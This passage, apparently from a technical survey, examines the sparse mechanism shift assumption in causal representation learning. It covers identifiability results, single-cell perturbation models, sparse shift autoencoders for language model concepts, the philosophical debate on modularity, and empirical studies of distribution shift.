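### Mechanism sparsity regularization

Lachapelle, Rodríguez López and colleagues (2021), in *Disentanglement via Mechanism Sparsity Regularization*, use the changes in x by looking for a model that fits the data with as few causal arrows as possible. Their main example is a series of images of a tree, a robot and a ball, together with a record of the commands that someone sends to the robot. The model makes three assumptions:

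- The image at time t is f(z^t) plus normal noise, where f is smooth, invertible and fixed.
- Each hidden variable depends on the past values of some hidden variables and on an observed variable a, which can be a command or the label of a context.
- Given the past and a, the hidden variables at any one time are independent.

The graph has arrows from past to present hidden variables and from the variable *a* to the hidden variables. If *a* labels contexts, the arrows from *a* show which mechanisms each intervention changes, and shifts are sparse when there are few of these arrows. Researchers don't need to know the intervention targets in advance, because the method learns them.

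To see why a wrong recoding needs extra arrows, consider data without a time dimension. Comparing context k with a reference context 0 gives

log p_k(z) − log p_0(z) = the sum, over the targets i, of log p_k(z_i) − log p_0(z_i).

The terms for all other variables cancel. The stretching factor of a recoding also cancels because it is the same in both contexts. The recoded model must therefore contain the same function, written in the new variables. For context 2 on the table, this function is 2r − 2, which equals √2(u1 − u2) − 2. It contains both rotated variables, so the rotated model needs two arrows from the context instead of the single arrow in the true model.

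In their later paper, Lachapelle and colleagues determine exactly which mixtures can remain. The learned version of hidden variable i may contain information about variable j only if every intervention on i also targets j. The table applies this rule to three hidden variables.

| Targets of the available interventions | What the method recovers |
|---|---|
| {1}, {2} and {3} | Each variable separately |
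| {2} only | Variable 2 separately, while the other two may be mixtures of all three |
| {1, 2}, {1, 3} and {2, 3} | Each variable separately |
| {1, 2, 3} only | No variable separately |

This leads to a graphical criterion for recovering everything. For each hidden variable i, the interventions that target i must have no other target in common:

the intersection of the target sets of all interventions on i = {i}.

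As with the Mechanism Shift Score, any two variables must sometimes change separately, but the criterion does not require interventions to have few targets. Ten interventions on ten hidden variables satisfy it even if each one changes nine of them, as long as the unchanged variable is different each time.

When the criterion holds, the method recovers the hidden variables up to their order and an invertible transformation of each one. For example, a learned coordinate might be the cube of the robot's position, and a person must still work out which coordinate belongs to the robot. If the mechanisms are normal with a fixed variance, as in one case of the 2021 theorem, only the order of the variables and the scale and zero point of each remain unknown.

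Causal arrows over time can separate the hidden variables, as interventions can. They are sufficient if every hidden variable depends on its own past and no two variables each influence the other. If the ball bounces off the robot and the robot also follows the ball, this condition fails, and their positions may remain mixed in the learned variables. A remote control that acts only on the robot would then separate out the robot's position, but the learned variable for the ball might still contain information about the robot.

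### What the guarantee requires

The learned model must reproduce the distribution of the data exactly, and its graph must have no more arrows than the true graph. Researchers don't know the true number of arrows, so in practice they penalize arrows or limit their number, and must choose how strictly.

The theorem also requires "sufficient influence", which means that an intervention on m hidden variables must affect them in m independent ways. Without a time dimension, a single intervention on two variables cannot do this. In context 4, the difference between the log densities is 2r + 2b − 4, which equals 2√2 × u1 − 4. Only one rotated variable appears, which is why requiring sparsity led to the wrong axes. One remedy is to use several interventions known to share the same targets, even if the targets themselves are unknown. A second intervention that moved the robot and the ball by different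 amounts would make u2 appear as well. Dynamics can also help meet the requirement, because the effect of an intervention then depends on the state of the system.

Dynamics can create a false economy of their own, as a numerical case of a counterexample by Lachapelle and colleagues shows. Suppose a command a moves the robot, and the two positions follow

- new r = 0.5r + 0.3b + a + noise
- new b = 0.3r + 0.5b + noise.

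In the rotated variables, the new u1 is 0.8 × u1 + a/√2 plus noise, and the new u2 is 0.2 × u2 − a/√2 plus noise. The original description has four arrows over time and one from the command, while the rotated one has two of each. The rotated description therefore has fewer arrows in total, four rather than five, but the original, which is the true one, has fewer arrows from the command. The theorem about arrows over time does not cover this case because it requires dynamics more varied than one fixed linear rule.

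The most restrictive assumption is that hidden variables have no effect on one another at the same moment. Lachapelle and colleagues argue that causes take time to act, so the assumption is reasonable when measurements are frequent enough. But if each case is measured only once, the assumption implies that the hidden variables are independent in every context and the causal graph among them is empty.

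In the 2021 simulations, a random neural network turned 10 hidden variables into 20 observed ones. With a suitable penalty on arrows, the method matched the true variables better than older methods. Without the penalty, it did about as well as the older methods, most of which recovered the hidden variables only as linear mixtures. When Lachapelle and colleagues broke one of the theorem's conditions, the penalty still usually helped, but less.

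### Single targets and known symmetries

Several results from 2023, including *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions*, allow hidden variables to cause one another at the same moment, but they require each intervention to target only one variable and every variable to have its own intervention. Mechanism sparsity regularization allows an intervention to target several variables, but does not allow variables to affect one another at the same moment. Neither approach applies when a cell is measured only once, after a perturbation has altered two processes and one of them has affected the other.

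Yao, Rancati and colleagues (2024), in *Unifying Causal Representation Learning with the Invariance Principle*, question how much causality contributes to such results. They show that 31 identification results are special cases of one theorem, which assumes the researcher knows that certain sets of data have something in common. Two photographs of one scene may share the exact values of some hidden variables. Two contexts may share the distribution of the variables that an intervention left alone, and different tasks may depend on the same variables. If the rest differs enough, a method finds the shared part by requiring the learned representation to preserve what the sets have in common.

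These symmetries need not come from interventions. In a simulation, Yao and colleagues found that methods designed for interventional data needed only some distributions to stay the same, whether or not a valid intervention had produced the data. They argue that causal assumptions are still needed to learn the graph among the variables, and therefore to predict the effects of new interventions.

The theory of mechanism sparsity supports this view. Lachapelle and colleagues remark that their proof does not strictly require a causal interpretation of the graph, and in data without a time dimension there are no arrows among the hidden variables to interpret. Sparsity then identifies variables that change separately, and calling them causes requires a further argument. Mechanism sparsity regularization can learn the targets, whereas the framework of Yao and colleagues generally requires researchers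 to know in advance which datasets share something.

### Perturbed cells

Gene perturbation experiments are a natural test because they supply hundreds of contexts. Researchers switch off or otherwise alter one or two genes in each cell, then count the RNA from thousands of genes. In *Learning Causal Representations of Single Cells via Sparse Mechanism Shift Modeling*, Lopez, Tagasovska and colleagues (2022) treat each perturbation as an intervention on a few hidden biological processes. In their model, each process has a normal distribution with mean 0, and a perturbation changes the mean only for the processes it targets. A neural network converts the processes into expected RNA counts for each gene. With K perturbations, the prior probability that a particular perturbation targets a particular process averages 1/(K + 1), or about 1% for 100 perturbations.

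They compared this model, sVAE+, with other variational autoencoders, which are neural networks that compress data into a few hidden variables. The plain VAE does not use information about which perturbation each cell received. The iVAE uses this information but lets every perturbation affect every hidden variable. The sVAE is the method from the 2021 paper, adapted to gene counts. It puts a penalty on targets, where sVAE+ uses a prior.

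The table's first three numeric columns come from simulations with 15 hidden variables, 100 perturbations and 500 cells per perturbation. The match score is the average correlation between each true variable and its learned counterpart. R² measures how well linear mixtures of the learned variables predict the true ones, and F1 measures how well the model found the targets. The last two columns show how poorly each model fitted cells with perturbations held out of training, so lower is better.

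| Model | Match score | R² | F1 for targets | Held-out misfit, simulated | Held-out misfit, leukaemia cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VAE | 0.46 | 0.82 | – | 327.1 | 776.4 |
| iVAE | 0.47 | 0.85 | 0.22 | 323.3 | 777.8 |
| sVAE | 0.72 | 0.84 | 0.31 | 318.3 | 776.0 |
| sVAE+ | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.51 | 315.4 | 775.1 |

In the simulations, all four models captured nearly the same information about the hidden variables, as their similar R² values indicate, but the models without sparsity left the variables mixed together, which is the rotation problem. Sparsity nearly doubled the match score. However, the simulated interventions were sparse by design, with about two targets each.

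The leukaemia data come from an experiment by Norman and colleagues in 2019. Lopez and colleagues used measurements of 3,000 genes in about 96,000 cells with 212 perturbations, and held out the 30 perturbations with the largest effects. After training, they adjusted only the part of each model that describes the held-out perturbations and kept the rest fixed. Comparing sVAE+ with the iVAE tests sparsity most directly, because sVAE+ becomes essentially the iVAE if every perturbation targets everything. The iVAE fitted new cells slightly better when their perturbations were in the training data, but sVAE+ was better by 2.7 points on the held-out perturbations. This is what we would expect if sparsity helps a model generalize. But the plain VAE, which uses no information about perturbations, was only 1.3 points behind sVAE+.

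A second test used data from Replogle and colleagues (2022), with 116,641 cells and 683 perturbations. Lopez and colleagues held out each of eight biological pathways in turn, and sVAE+ had the best fit for six. It never beat the iVAE by more than about 2.2 points, on scores between 1,550 and 1,890. The older sparse model, the sVAE, beat the iVAE on only three of the eight pathways, so the gain may depend as much on how a model imposes sparsity as on sparsity itself.

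Lopez and colleagues describe the margin as significant, but they give no error bars for the real data. In their simulations, scores on held-out perturbations had standard deviations of 2.5 to 4.6 points, as large as most of the differences on real cells. The true hidden variables in real cells are also unknown, so a better fit is only indirect evidence that the model found the right ones. In the learned model, a single perturbation often affected several hidden variables. Lopez and colleagues warn that feedback between pathways can spread a change in the hours or days before measurement. Their model cannot represent this because it has no arrows between processes.

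More recent work has improved the predictions without settling whether sparsity is responsible. *Interpretable Causal Representation Learning for Biological Data in the Pathway Space* (2025) describes perturbation data as an ideal testbed for causal representation learning, but notes that the large number of genes makes the data difficult to model. *What Makes a Representation Good for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction?* (2026) introduces PerturbedVAE, which separates the signals specific to a perturbation from the rest of a cell's activity. PerturbedVAE outperformed earlier causal models on the Norman data and also did best on the Replogle data. For unseen combinations of perturbations, its predictions of average gene activity had an R² of 0.98 across all genes. This measure is lenient if most genes barely respond, because predicting no change would be nearly right for them. The comparison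 is also between whole models, so it doesn't show how much sparse shifts contribute.

*Learning Latent Dynamical Causal Processes for Single-Cell Perturbation Prediction* (2026) models how hidden processes evolve over time after a perturbation. Its guarantee relies on both fitting the data and keeping certain features invariant across contexts. The model generalized better to unseen perturbations, which supports modelling the dynamics but again does not test sparsity separately.

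### Concepts inside language models

Language models represent text as long lists of numbers, called activations, and researchers want to know which directions in these lists correspond to which concepts. A common tool, the sparse autoencoder, describes each activation with a few active features, but nothing guarantees that each feature is a single concept. *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (Joshi, Dittadi and colleagues, 2025) instead applies sparsity to the differences between pairs of texts. In one example, "pretty pink round matte frame" becomes "ugly grey round metallic frame", which changes only three of the five concepts that describe the text.

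The method assumes that activations are a linear function of the concepts. The difference between two activations is then

δz = A δc,

where δc lists the changes in the concepts and the columns of A are the directions to recover. Concepts that never change within a pair drop out, so the activations need only as many dimensions as there are changing concepts. Joshi and colleagues prove that fitting these differences without a sparsity constraint identifies the concept changes only up to an invertible linear mixture. Allowing no more changes on average than there really are identifies each concept up to order and scale. In practice, they limit the total size of the changes, because the number of changes is hard to optimize directly.

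The conditions closely resemble those for interventions on hidden variables. For any two concepts, some pairs of texts must change the first without changing the second. Each pair is allowed to change all the concepts but one, and researchers don't need to label which concepts changed. The sizes of the changes must also vary continuously, which rules out two concepts that always change by the same amount, as the robot and the ball did in context 4.

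Joshi and colleagues report that the method recovered concepts in several language datasets and models. In many settings it outperformed both ordinary sparse autoencoders and methods that require labelled examples. Sparse shifts therefore seem to have helped, although the method also benefits from using paired texts.

The shifts in this method are changes in the values of concepts, not in mechanisms. If one concept causes another, a change in the first concept's mechanism alone can alter the values of both. Success with pairs of texts is therefore not direct evidence for the sparse mechanism shift assumption.

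## Whether real changes are sparse, and whether that can be checked

Proofs about sparse shifts show what researchers could learn if mechanisms changed sparsely, but whether real mechanisms do so is an empirical question. Researchers mostly defend the assumption with general arguments about how causal systems are built and altered. Only a few studies have measured real shifts in a way that gives evidence for or against it.

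### Mechanisms that can change separately

The oldest argument for sparse changes is that mechanisms are physically distinct, so one can change while the others stay the same. Schölkopf and colleagues credit early work on this idea to the economist Trygve Haavelmo, who assumed that changing one equation of a model leaves the others intact. They compare such a change to walking around an object, which changes the viewpoint but not the object's shape or the lighting.

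This argument supports independence more directly than rarity. If mechanisms can change separately, any number of them may have changed by the time researchers compare two contexts. Suppose each of four mechanisms has a 5% chance of changing in any year, independently of the others, and never returns to an earlier form. The probability that two datasets differ in all four mechanisms is about 1 in 160,000 if they were collected a year apart, and 83% if they were collected 60 years apart. The argument therefore favours sparse shifts mainly between contexts that are close together, which fits the word "small" in the hypothesis of Schölkopf and colleagues.

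Independence between changes in mechanisms does not imply that those changes are rare, although Janzing and Garrido Mejia (2022) come close to deriving rarity from independence in *Phenomenological Causality*. They argue that a change in P(X) provides no information about how P(Y | X) changed, so without further evidence it is often reasonable to assume that P(Y | X) stayed the same. But if the change in P(X) is uninformative, learning about it does not alter the probability that P(Y | X) changed. Assuming no change is therefore reasonable only if that probability was already low.

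Some philosophers also dispute the premise that mechanisms can change separately, a property they call modularity. Nancy Cartwright argues in *Modularity* that causal systems need not have this property and generally lack it. Suppose a motor turns a cog with 20 teeth, which drives one wheel with 40 teeth and another with 80, so the wheels turn at a half and a quarter of the motor's speed. If only the cog can be replaced, any change in its number of teeth changes both ratios. A cog with 30 teeth, for example, makes them three quarters and three eighths. The motor's speed causes the speed of each wheel, but neither mechanism can change without the other.

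Cartwright's main opponents have been Daniel Hausman and James Woodward, who defend the causal Markov condition. Under this condition, a variable is independent of everything it does not affect, given its direct causes. The causal factorization relies on this condition. Hausman and Woodward (1999) argued that the condition is implicit in the view that causes can be used to manipulate their effects. Cartwright rejected both the condition and its supposed connection to modularity in *Against modularity, the causal Markov condition and any link between the two* (2009, first published in 2002).

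In *Modularity and the Causal Markov Condition* (2004), Hausman and Woodward accepted that Cartwright had exposed gaps in their argument, and they reconstructed it. They added in *Manipulation and the causal Markov condition* (2004) that violations of the condition would conflict with a widely shared expectation that correlations do not arise spontaneously. Cartwright replied in *From metaphysics to method* (2006) that their proof is invalid. She also objected that its premise is about whether a relation that passes a certain test is causal, not whether causes can be used to manipulate their effects.

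Resolving this dispute would not settle whether shifts are sparse. If Hausman and Woodward are right, mechanisms can change separately, but they may still all change between most contexts. If Cartwright is right about a particular pair of mechanisms, those two always change together. In a system of 100 mechanisms, the shifts could still be sparse, but they would not be independent, so guarantees that assume independent shifts would not apply.

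A defender of modularity could also reply that the cog's size is an unmeasured cause. Once researchers record it, both relations stay fixed and only the distribution of cog sizes changes. This is a good reply in the machine's case, but it makes modularity depend on measuring the right variables.

### Few targets at a time

A more direct argument that changes are rare is that people usually act on only a few mechanisms. Researchers design experiments this way because a result is hard to interpret if the treatment altered everything, and engineers often have similar reasons. *Causal Mechanism Estimation in Multi-Sensor Systems Across Multiple Domains* (Yu, Pychynski and Huber, 2025) describes a leakage test in which a machine pumps air into a chamber and measures how far the pressure falls. The measured variables are temperature, air flow, and the pressure before and after the test. Batches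 of products may differ in the size of the leak, which alters only the mechanism of the final pressure, or in the air flow that the factory sets for each type of product.

In every scenario that Yu and colleagues describe, only one of the four mechanisms changes. But they based these scenarios on their understanding of the manufacturing process and simulated the data, so they did not measure how often real batches differ in only one mechanism.

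An intervention may also affect more than its intended target, as gene editing often does. This is a stronger objection to assuming known targets than to assuming sparse shifts, because an edit that alters five unintended genes out of 3,000 is still sparse. Unintended changes are a problem for sparse shifts if the same ones accompany every edit of a particular gene, because the mechanisms involved then never change separately.

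Natural events are less selective. A war or recession may alter wages, prices, migration and government policy at once, and a new hospital may have different patients, staff and equipment from every hospital already in a study. Mameche and colleagues recognize a version of this problem in their 2023 work on independent changes, where one guarantee requires additional data to come from the same hospitals rather than new ones.

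A dense shift does not necessarily ruin the comparison, however. A pair of contexts that differ in every mechanism adds the same amount to every graph's Mechanism Shift Score, so it does not affect their ranking. Suppose researchers have ten annual datasets from one country, with a war between the fifth and the sixth. Of the 45 pairs of years, 25 straddle the war and may be useless, but the other 20 can still reveal causal directions. This works only if some pairs differ in just a few mechanisms, and data from ten unrelated hospitals might not include any such pair.

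### The ball track

Janzing and Garrido Mejia give a third reason to expect sparse changes to follow the causal factorization. In their example, a child places a ball at position X on a sloping track, and two light barriers further along measure its speed, Y. An older child tends to choose higher positions, which changes P(X) but not P(Y | X). Moving the light barriers to where the ball has slowed down changes P(Y | X) but not P(X). Changing P(Y) without changing P(X | Y) is much harder.

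The table illustrates this with invented numbers. Children start the ball high or low on the track, and the light barriers record it as fast or slow.

| Situation | High start | Fast, given high start | Fast, given low start | Fast overall | High start, given fast | High start, given slow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original set-up | 50% | 80% | 20% | 50% | 80% | 20% |
| Older child | 80% | 80% | 20% | 68% | 94% | 50% |
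| Light barriers moved | 50% | 60% | 10% | 35% | 86% | 31% |
| Only P(Y) changes | 61% | 89% | 35% | 68% | 80% | 20% |

The last row would occur only if the children chose the high start 61% of the time and someone adjusted the track so that the chances of a fast ball became exactly 89% and 35%. Janzing and Garrido Mejia call such a combination "contrived tuning" because it takes at least two precisely matched actions.

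They also prove part of this claim. Suppose X and Y have the same finite number of possible values, every combination has a positive probability, and the table of joint probabilities has full rank. If P(X) changes to P′(X) while P(Y | X) stays fixed, then P(Y) and P(X | Y) must both change. To see why P(X | Y) must change, suppose it did not. Bayes' rule would then give

P′(x) P(y | x) / P′(y) = P(x) P(y | x) / P(y),

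and therefore P′(x) P(y) = P(x) P′(y). Summing over y gives P′(x) = P(x), which contradicts the assumption that P(X) changed. P(Y) must change because, with full rank, different distributions of X produce different distributions of Y.

The claim is less convincing for a change in P(X | Y) alone. Janzing and Garrido Mejia write that this also requires changing both P(X) and P(Y | X), but changing only P(Y | X) can be enough. In the earlier example, the slope and the noise variance of Y changed in a way that left P(Y) unchanged. Someone could do the same here by adjusting only the track, although the changes for high and low starts would have to offset each other.

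Tuning is also more plausible when someone is trying to hit a target. A teacher who wants the ball to arrive at the same speeds whoever is playing might flatten the track for older children. P(X) and P(Y | X) would then change together while P(Y) stayed fixed.

Even where nobody tunes anything, the argument limits sparse changes in the wrong factorization but does not rule out dense changes in the right one. Janzing and Garrido Mejia assume that each "elementary action", such as replacing the child or moving the light barriers, changes at most one mechanism. Two contexts separated by three such actions therefore differ in at most three mechanisms. The number of actions may be only one between successive runs of the ball track and thousands between two countries.

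### Which variables to count

How many mechanisms change also depends on which variables researchers include. Perry and colleagues imagine a range of causal models, from the microscopic laws of physics, which never shift, to models with so few variables that every mechanism shifts because many of its causes are unmeasured. They expect few detectable shifts in the models between these extremes.

In the earlier example of six countries, better insulation changed the heating mechanism in one country and expensive fuel changed it in another. If researchers also measured insulation and fuel prices, the heating mechanism would be the same everywhere, but the distributions of insulation and fuel prices would change instead, so there would be no fewer changes. Measuring an omitted cause would reduce the number of changes if that cause affected many variables. For example, a change in hospital staffing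 might alter ten measured mechanisms, and measuring staffing could reduce those ten changes to one.

With some choices of variables, no variable can be changed alone. Janzing and Garrido Mejia give the example of the hours a person spends each day on work, exercise, sleep and everything else. These must add up to 24, so no action can change only one of them.

Averaging creates a different problem, because the causal direction between two averages can depend on which actions are available as well as on the system itself. Suppose X1 causes Y1 and Y2 causes X2, but researchers record only the average of X1 and X2 and the average of Y1 and Y2. Someone who acts on X1 and Y1 will conclude that the X average causes the Y average, while someone who acts on X2 and Y2 will conclude the opposite. Many economic variables, such as national income, are aggregates of this kind.

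Janzing and Garrido Mejia respond by defining causal direction in terms of the available actions. X causes Y if every elementary action changes exactly one of P(X) and P(Y | X). This avoids the circularity of defining interventions and causal structure in terms of each other. But it also means that an elementary action changes only one mechanism by definition. The definition does not help to answer the remaining empirical question of how many elementary actions usually separate two contexts.

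### What real datasets show

Budhathoki, Janzing and colleagues (2021), in *Why did the distribution change?*, offer a way to measure how evenly a change is spread across mechanisms. They use relative entropy, D, a measure of how much one distribution differs from another. If P is the old distribution and P′ the new one, then

D(P′ ‖ P) = the sum, over all variables X_j, of D(P′(X_j | parents of X_j) ‖ P(X_j | parents of X_j)),

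where each term is averaged over the new distribution of the parents. An unchanged mechanism contributes zero.

In the invented example of Austria and Switzerland, the total change is 0.5 nats, and the altitude distribution accounts for all of it. The formula also holds for the reversed factorization, but there the same total is split evenly, with P(T) and P(A | T) contributing 0.25 nats each. This measure is more informative than a count of changed factors when some changes are large and others tiny.

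Budhathoki and colleagues applied a related method to the difference in income between men and women. They treated men and women as the two contexts and used three variables from 30,718 records of the 1994 US census: education, occupation, and whether a person earned more than $50,000. In their graph, education affects occupation and income, and occupation affects income. They replaced the mechanisms for women with those for men, one at a time, and recorded how much the average of the income variable changed. Since the result depends on the order of the replacements, they averaged over all possible orders.

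The mechanism that determines occupation given education accounted for most of the difference, and the contributions of the other two mechanisms were close to zero. A sparse shift would look like this, but the result is weak evidence for one, because a mechanism can change without affecting average income, or in ways that cancel out. The directions in the graph also came from background knowledge, and its three variables leave out a great deal. Budhathoki and colleagues point out that men and women with the same level of education often study different subjects. If the data included the subject, some of the change attributed to occupation might be attributed to the choice of subject instead. Budhathoki and colleagues also write that mechanisms "always change" in a system with many variables and a changing environment, such as a supply chain.

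Larger studies compare two blocks of variables instead of individual mechanisms. In *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, Liu, Wang and colleagues trained models to predict an outcome Y from features X in one place or period and tested them in another. They divided the loss of accuracy into parts due to changes in P(X) and in P(Y | X) by comparing outcomes at feature values that were common in both datasets. The table gives some of their results.

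| Data | Source and target | Loss of accuracy (percentage points) | Share due to P(Y given X) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | California, Puerto Rico | 10.3 | 89% |
| Residential mobility | Mississippi, Hawaii | 8.3 | 82% |
| Taxi journeys | New York, Bogotá | 16.1 | 100% |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska, Louisiana | 16.5 | 62% |
| Traffic accidents | California, Oregon | 21.6 | 60% |
| Public health insurance | 2010, 2017 | 6.4 | 13% |

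Changes in P(Y | X) accounted for over half of the loss in 87% of the 169 dataset pairs where accuracy fell by more than eight points, although the paper's introduction gives 80%. In its August 2025 revision, *Rethinking Distribution Shifts* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) extended the work to eight datasets, 172 pairs and 45 methods. Changes in P(Y | X) were still the most common kind of shift, and methods designed to be robust performed no better than ordinary ones.

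These results count against the common assumption that only P(X) changes. They are much weaker evidence about sparsity, because P(Y | X) is a mechanism only if X contains all the direct causes of Y and none of its effects. In the weather station example, P(A | T), which is used to predict altitude from temperature, would change even though the only mechanism that changed was P(A). Liu and colleagues suspect that missing features, such as local economic conditions that affect income, explain much of what they found. The studies also treat the features as a single block, so they cannot show how many of the features' mechanisms changed. Finally, the 169 pairs are not a representative sample of real shifts, because Liu and colleagues selected pairs with a large loss of accuracy.

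Some of their other results suggest more stability. In five widely used comparisons between demographic groups, models trained on the largest group did nearly as well on the smallest group as models trained for that group. One comparison used the same census data as Budhathoki and colleagues, with white men as the source and non-white women as the target. The relation between a person's features and income therefore transferred well between these two groups. This agrees with the study of men and women, where the income mechanism contributed negligibly.

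Nastl and Hardt, in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, tested a common prediction from stable mechanisms. If the mechanism of the outcome stays fixed, a model that uses only the outcome's causes should work better in new contexts than one that also uses its effects and other correlated features. They examined 16 tasks in health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, and classified the features partly from published research. For diabetes, where the contexts were racial groups, they classified only four of 25 features as clearly causal, including education and former smoking, and six as effects of the disease, including high blood pressure.

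In all 16 tasks, models that used every feature were more accurate than models that used only causal features, in both the original and new contexts. Their accuracy also dropped by no more than that of the causal-feature models when the context changed. Nastl and Hardt stress that these results do not contradict the theory, which assumes that the data include all the causes of the outcome and that the outcome's mechanism stays fixed. They question whether those assumptions are realistic.

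Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, looked more closely at three of the tasks. Many of the features labelled as causal had the least stable relation to the outcome, including race and place of birth in the income task. Machlanski and colleagues infer that either the labels were wrong or there were unmeasured common causes. Many non-causal features had a stable relation to the outcome, so leaving them out only discarded useful information.

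Machlanski and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with the equation y = ax + s(b·r) + noise, where s scales the relation between y and the features r. The models learn from data with s = 1. Suppose there is one feature r, both coefficients are 1, and x, r and the noise are independent with variance 1. In a new context, a model that uses both x and r has an expected squared error of 1 + (1 − s)², while a model that uses only x has an error of 1 + s². The second model is better only if s falls below 0.5, so leaving out r does not help when the shift is modest. They call r non-causal, but if the equation describes how y arises, r is a cause with an unstable effect, and the example compares stable features with unstable ones.

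Nastl and Hardt's findings may even be what we should expect if shifts are sparse. When a model uses every variable in a system, its prediction of Y depends only on the mechanism of Y and the mechanisms of the variables that Y directly affects. If Y has three direct effects and each mechanism independently has a 10% chance of changing, all four mechanisms stay fixed 66% of the time. The model then remains valid and has more information than one that uses only the causes of Y. A model limited to the causes stays valid 90% of the time, but is usually less accurate. We therefore cannot tell from the study whether shifts are dense, or sparse and leave most predictive relations intact.

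None of these studies counts how many mechanisms change between natural contexts in a system whose graph is known. The protein data come closest, and most of the mechanisms in them seemed to change between conditions. The single-cell results are only indirect evidence. There is no good estimate of how common sparse shifts are, and their frequency probably varies a great deal between laboratories and societies.

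### Whether the assumption can be tested

Perry and colleagues say their method requires sparsity, which is "not easily verifiable". Mameche and colleagues cite the same difficulty as a reason to assume that changes are independent rather than sparse. The difficulty is practical, because under ideal conditions one could determine from the data how many mechanisms had changed.

Researchers can learn how many mechanisms changed without knowing which graph is correct if all contexts share one graph, faithfulness holds for the graph that includes the context variable, they have measured the relevant common causes, and their tests make no errors. Under these conditions, no graph has a lower count of changed conditionals than the true one, so the lowest count among all candidate graphs is the true number of changed mechanisms, even if several graphs tie. If all ten mechanisms in a system have changed,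 for example, every graph will have a count of ten, and the researchers will know that the shift is dense. Perry and colleagues allow an unmeasured common cause that is constant within each context, such as a national law, because it cannot create correlations within a context.

The same reasoning gives a test that does not require comparing graphs. A variable whose mechanism has changed has no stable conditional distribution, while any other variable has at least one, its distribution given its parents. Researchers can therefore count the changed mechanisms by counting the variables with no stable conditional distribution. For the 11 proteins, each variable has 1,024 possible conditioning sets.

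In real samples, this test tends to undercount changes. Suppose ten mechanisms all change, each by moving the average of its variable by a tenth of a standard deviation. With 500 observations per context, a standard test at the 5% level detects each change only about 35% of the time. Researchers would detect three or four of the ten changes on average and might conclude that the shift was sparse. With 5,000 observations per context, they would almost always detect all ten. Searching through many conditionals makes the undercount worse, because a mechanism counts as changed only if every test detects a difference. Failing to detect a change is evidence that a mechanism stayed the same only if the test had a good chance of detecting a change.

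Coordinated changes, which violate faithfulness, also make the count too low, and researchers cannot use the same count to check faithfulness. But they need faithfulness only to conclude that changes are sparse. The lowest count across graphs is never higher than the count for the true graph, whether or not faithfulness holds. So if there are ten variables and the count is ten for every graph, all ten measured mechanisms have changed.

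That conclusion still depends on having measured the common causes, since a hidden cause can make sparse shifts look dense. Feedback loops and poorly fitting tests can also raise the count. A high count therefore shows that counting changes will not work well for these variables, but it does not show that shifts would be dense in a more complete model. However, anyone who defends sparsity by blaming every high count on unmeasured causes makes the hypothesis impossible to refute.

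Causal discovery often depends on how many changes are large enough to detect. Suppose X causes Y with a slope of 1 and a noise variance of 1. In a second context, the variance of X rises from 1 to 4 and the slope rises to 1.02. Both mechanisms have changed, so perfect tests would count two changes in each direction and leave a tie. With 500 observations per context, researchers will nearly always detect the change in P(X), but will detect the change in slope only about 7% of the time. In the reversed direction, the variance of Y rises from 2 to about 5.2 and the slope of X on Y rises from 0.5 to 0.79, and both changes are easy to detect. Tests will therefore usually find one change in the true direction and two in the reversed one, so choosing the direction with fewer changes gives the right answer even though the shift is dense.

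This works because the large change in X has a strong effect on Y. If the slope were about 0.1, the variance of Y would rise only from 1.01 to about 1.04. Researchers would probably miss that change and so count one change in each direction. In the near coincidence described earlier, missed changes even favoured the wrong direction.

Collecting more data can also remove the advantage. With a million observations per context, researchers would detect the change in the slope from 1 to 1.02, and the count would be tied again. They can avoid this by deciding in advance how large a change must be to count. The assumption then becomes that few mechanisms change by more than that amount. Researchers can check this by estimating the size of each change, provided they have the right graph and have measured the common causes.
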